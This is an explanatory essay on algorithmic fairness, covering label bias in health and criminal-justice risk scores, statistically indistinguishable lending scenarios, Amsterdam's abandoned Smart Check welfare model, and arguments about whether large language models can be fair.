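Changing the target nearly doubled the share of black patients among those with the highest scores, without a fairness constraint or new features. The score's manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. In those data, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. An index that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess to 7,758.

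Researchers call this kind of error label bias, the label being the outcome a model learns to predict. Adding features may not correct it. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that uses age, body mass index and race to predict whether a doctor has diagnosed diabetes. Even if its scores are calibrated to doctors' diagnoses, they understate how many people have the disease, especially among black, Asian and Hispanic patients, whose diabetes doctors more often miss. Including race does not prevent this, because the labels don't record the missed cases.

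Blood tests can reveal those cases, and the hospital already had records of illness as well as cost. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method for choosing the least biased of several available labels and tests it on 1,024 patients' records. The method helps only if the data include a better label.

### Calibrated to arrests

Courts usually have no better label. Nobody observes all offending, so developers train and test risk tools on re-arrests or reconvictions.

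Suppose the outcome on file for the 120 people is re-arrest, and that the police catch everyone in group 1 who reoffends but only 80% of those who reoffend in group 2. Of the 10 people in group 2 with a score of 0.8, the police re-arrest 8, but all 10 reoffend. Of the 50 with a score of 0.2, the police re-arrest 10, but on average 12.5 reoffend. If the court flags everyone at 0.8, the figures depend on which outcome one uses:

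| | Re-arrest, group 1 | Re-arrest, group 2 | Reoffending, group 1 | Reoffending, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome, at score 0.8 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Have the outcome, at score 0.2 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% | 50% | 37.5% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 4.8% | 20% | 0% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 56% | 20% | 56% |

The score is perfectly calibrated to re-arrest, but it understates the chance of reoffending in group 2. The gap in false positive rates is also wider than it appears in the court's data, because the two people in group 2 who look wrongly flagged did reoffend. The false negative rates stay the same only because the police miss the same share of group 2's reoffenders at both scores.

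Perfect prediction of re-arrest would end the conflict between calibration and balance, but not this unfairness. The court would detain every reoffender in group 1 but only 80% of those in group 2, and its data would show no errors.

It is uncertain how far this describes real courts. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) cites ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, especially for drug and traffic offences. It shows that the likelihood of arrest for violent crime also varies with the offender's race, although some researchers had considered those arrests the least biased measure available. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) finds a gap of 12.42% to 19.01% in recorded reoffending between otherwise similar black and white people in the COMPAS data. It calls this a strong indication of bias in arrests but not conclusive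 proof. People who look similar in the data may still differ in ways the data omit.

An auditor who cannot measure label bias can still calculate how much of it would change a conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) does this for COMPAS and a tool built on Pennsylvania sentencing data. It represents label bias by one number and calculates how large that number must be to contradict a given finding about fairness, so a finding is fragile if a small amount of bias is enough to contradict it.

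Label bias can even make extra features harmful. Suppose 40% of people reoffend in each of two equally large neighbourhoods, but the police catch all the reoffenders in the first and only half in the second. A model trained on arrests without neighbourhood data gives everyone a risk of 0.3, which is too low but treats equally risky people alike. If the model also uses neighbourhood, it gives people in the first a risk of 0.4 and people in the second 0.2. This predicts arrests better but wrongly implies that reoffending rates differ. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) gives conditions under which omitting a feature is guaranteed to improve predictions of the true outcome.

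This does not refute the argument that what is impossible with rich records is also impossible with poor ones, because a court with more features could still ignore the neighbourhood. But if the court can check its predictions only against arrests, it cannot learn that it should ignore the neighbourhood.

### Two situations that no statistical test can tell apart

Even with accurate labels, statistics may not show whether a score is fair. Hardt and colleagues prove this by constructing two lending scenarios. Let A be an applicant's group, 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Y be 1 if the applicant would repay a loan and −1 otherwise.

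In the first scenario, 88% of group 1 and 12% of group −1 would repay. The bank sees each applicant's financial activity, which equals Y plus random noise from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Activity is therefore related to group only through repayment. The most accurate score is

R = activity + A,

so the bank adds a point for members of group 1 and subtracts one for members of group −1.

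In the second scenario, the chance of repaying depends only on wealth, and the most accurate score is wealth itself:

R = wealth, with P(Y = 1) = 1/(1 + e^(−2 × wealth)).

Wealth in group 1 follows a mixture of two bell curves, one centred on 2 (with 88% of the weight) and the other on 0. In group −1, the curve with 88% of the weight is centred on −2 and the other on 0.

These numbers make the scores identically distributed. In the first scenario, a member of group 1 has a score of 1 + Y + noise, which is centred on 2 for the 88% who repay and on 0 for the rest. That is exactly how wealth is distributed in group 1 in the second scenario, and group −1 matches in the same way. Repayment matches too. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone with score r repays in the first scenario are

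e^(2A) × e^(2(r − A)) = e^(2r),

where the first factor comes from the group's base rate and the second from the applicant's activity. The group cancels out, leaving the same odds as for someone with wealth r in the second scenario.

Suppose two applicants, one from each group, both score 1 and so have an 88% chance of repaying. In the first scenario, the member of group 1 needed an activity of 0 to reach this score, while the member of group −1 needed 2. In the second, both have a wealth of 1. Many people would object to the score as profiling in the first scenario but accept it in the second.

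Any test that uses only outcomes, groups and scores must give the same result in both scenarios. In both, the score is calibrated in Chouldechova's sense but has unequal error rates. Subtracting A from the score equalizes the error rates in either scenario. In the first, only activity remains in the score, which looks like an obvious improvement. In the second, the subtraction gives members of group −1 two more points than equally wealthy members of group 1, a kind of affirmative action that needs its own justification.

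So no such test can show whether a score penalizes people for their group or relies on a cause of repayment that happens to differ between groups. Neither unlimited data nor access to the features would help, since one can always describe wealth as activity plus group. Answering the question requires knowing how the data were generated. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) suggest using experiments and expert knowledge, for example by showing doctors two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group. They warn that few aspects of a concept like ethnicity are as easy to vary as a name, so such experiments can underestimate discrimination.

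The construction shows that this ambiguity is possible, not that it affects every lender. Hardt and colleagues conclude that neither passing nor failing their test of equal error rates proves whether a system is fair. They recommend the test for finding problems that need investigation, and ask users to choose reliable outcomes first.

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" favors equal error rates partly because they make the decision-maker bear the losses from poor information. In its sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, the scores predicted default less accurately for minority groups than for white borrowers. For a hypothetical lender, a single cutoff earned 99.3% of the maximum profit. Giving people who would not default the same chance of a loan in every group earned 92.8%, and equalizing both error rates earned 80.2%. A lender under either requirement would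 gain from collecting better data on the groups it predicts badly. But equalizing both error rates also made loans slightly harder to get for reliable borrowers in every group.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. An investigation can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits, so a mistaken one does harm. Lighthouse Reports analyzed the model with the city's cooperation in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and returned the totals. As far as Lighthouse Reports knows, this arrangement is the first of its kind, according to its overview of the project, *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

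The model's 15 features did not include gender, nationality or age. According to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished by the Pulitzer Center from a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The training data had two weaknesses. The labels depended partly on investigators' subjective judgement, as the city admitted, and more than half of the cases counted as worth investigating, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

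Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show how much the choice of measure matters:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

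As with COMPAS, the flags were more reliable for the group with the higher false positive rate. The figures imply that investigators considered 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones worth investigating.

The city chose to equalize the second row, to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly across groups. This is a weaker protection than equal false positive rates. At these base rates, wrongly flagging 15% of each group would mean a false positive rate of 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still be more likely to face an investigation.

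Early tests on real applications found that the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those with a Western one, and men more often than women. Caseworkers' mistakes, by contrast, more often affected women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among cases worth investigating, it gave people with a Western nationality more weight and people with a non-Western nationality less. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. This weakened the link the model could learn between nationality and suspicion. Western and non-Western applicants then had almost the same share of mistaken flags. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and so did the gap in how often flags were wrong.

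Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs "mathematically guaranteed" when the true rates differ between groups, which is a stronger claim than the theorems support. Improving one measure of fairness does not always worsen another, although it did in Amsterdam's correction. Suppose the court with the 120 people flags only 10 of the people at 0.8 in each group, instead of all of them. The gap in false positive rates shrinks from 15 percentage points to 2, and 20% of flags in each group are still wrong. The groups now also have equal selection rates and equal shares of wrongly flagged members. However, the court misses 73% of the people with the outcome in group 1, up from 20%.

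The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023, and the bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was no better at identifying those who should be investigated. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cutoff could have fixed the excess flags but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. The applicants may have differed from those in the earlier tests, the danger described in Lechner and colleagues' theorems. With so few applications in each group, chance may also have contributed.

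The project manager wanted another year of testing, but he could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. In November 2023 the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. He later explained that he would have found such a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. It went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had also found to be biased.

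A council of welfare recipients and advocates had also objected that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that correcting for nationality would not ensure fairness for smaller groups such as migrant women. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

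### What an official register disclosed

The Dutch government's public Algorithm Register has an entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, that is detailed in some respects. It lists the kinds of data the model used, three impact assessments and the stages of human review. It also states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it assesses applications better than staff do.

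The entry does not name the measure of equality behind the first claim or mention that another measure might give a different answer. It says that the city trained the model on historical data but not that the labels were partly subjective. The entry was last changed in September 2025, almost two years after the city ended the project. That version gave the model's status as "out of use" but still listed both advantages and did not mention the pilot's results.

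This matters beyond Amsterdam because the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, provides for the registration of high-risk systems. The public can learn from a register that a system exists, but they cannot assess a claim that it is fair without knowing the measure, the label and the population behind the claim. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which audits a public employment agency using five years of real decisions, notes that comparatively few public-sector systems in use have been independently evaluated.

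### Language models

The court, the bank and the city each had a fixed list of features and one outcome to predict. A large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text and can respond to almost any written request, has neither. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that the usual fairness criteria therefore do not extend to such models. Earlier theorems show that certain criteria conflict with each other, but Anthis and colleagues claim that a general-purpose model cannot satisfy even one nontrivial criterion across all its uses.

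One obstacle is that nobody can simply delete group membership from text. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a story about Alice, who finds it easy to travel in South America because she is from Portugal. If an editor replaces "Portugal" with "a country", the reader can no longer infer that Alice probably went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. Text can also reveal a person's background without mentioning it, and language models can guess age, location and gender from what people write online.

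Removing sensitive information would also help some users and harm others. A bank may want a model to ignore gender, but a doctor may need it to consider sex or pregnancy. If a developer removed every attribute that is sensitive in some setting, little useful information might remain.

Group criteria also have to be evaluated on a particular population. A county can test a risk tool on its own defendants, but a language model's training text is not a sample of any particular set of people, and its users are all over the world. Anthis and colleagues cite a theorem by Lechner and colleagues that no useful model can be fair for every population. Individual fairness would need a similarity metric for each use, and counterfactual fairness would need a causal model. Developers also combine models, for instance by having a language model write instructions for an image generator, and the combined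 system can be unfair even if each model is fair.

The assumption of known risk also fits free text poorly. If every applicant writes a different letter, each record belongs to one person, so every risk is 0 or 1. A bank could group similar letters, but it would have to decide which differences matter.

These are serious obstacles to certifying a model as fair in general, but they don't prevent anyone from testing a particular use. A bank that uses a language model to score loan applications can measure its error rates on the bank's own applicants, as it would for any other classifier. Anthis and colleagues recommend testing each context this way, and want developers to share information about how people actually use their models. They acknowledge that they did not develop their argument mathematically, and that a new framework designed for general-purpose systems might avoid the difficulties.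 They are too pessimistic when they write that the classical criteria cannot hold at the same time in practice "even to an approximation", since Bell and Bynum found many models on real data that nearly satisfied several at once.

A flexible model might even help if it could follow an instruction to apply the fairness standard appropriate to each task. Anthis and colleagues think this is possible but warn that a model used to correct another could reinforce its own blind spots. Developers could use such models to test many more situations than people can check by hand, but someone would still have to decide what counts as fair in each situation.
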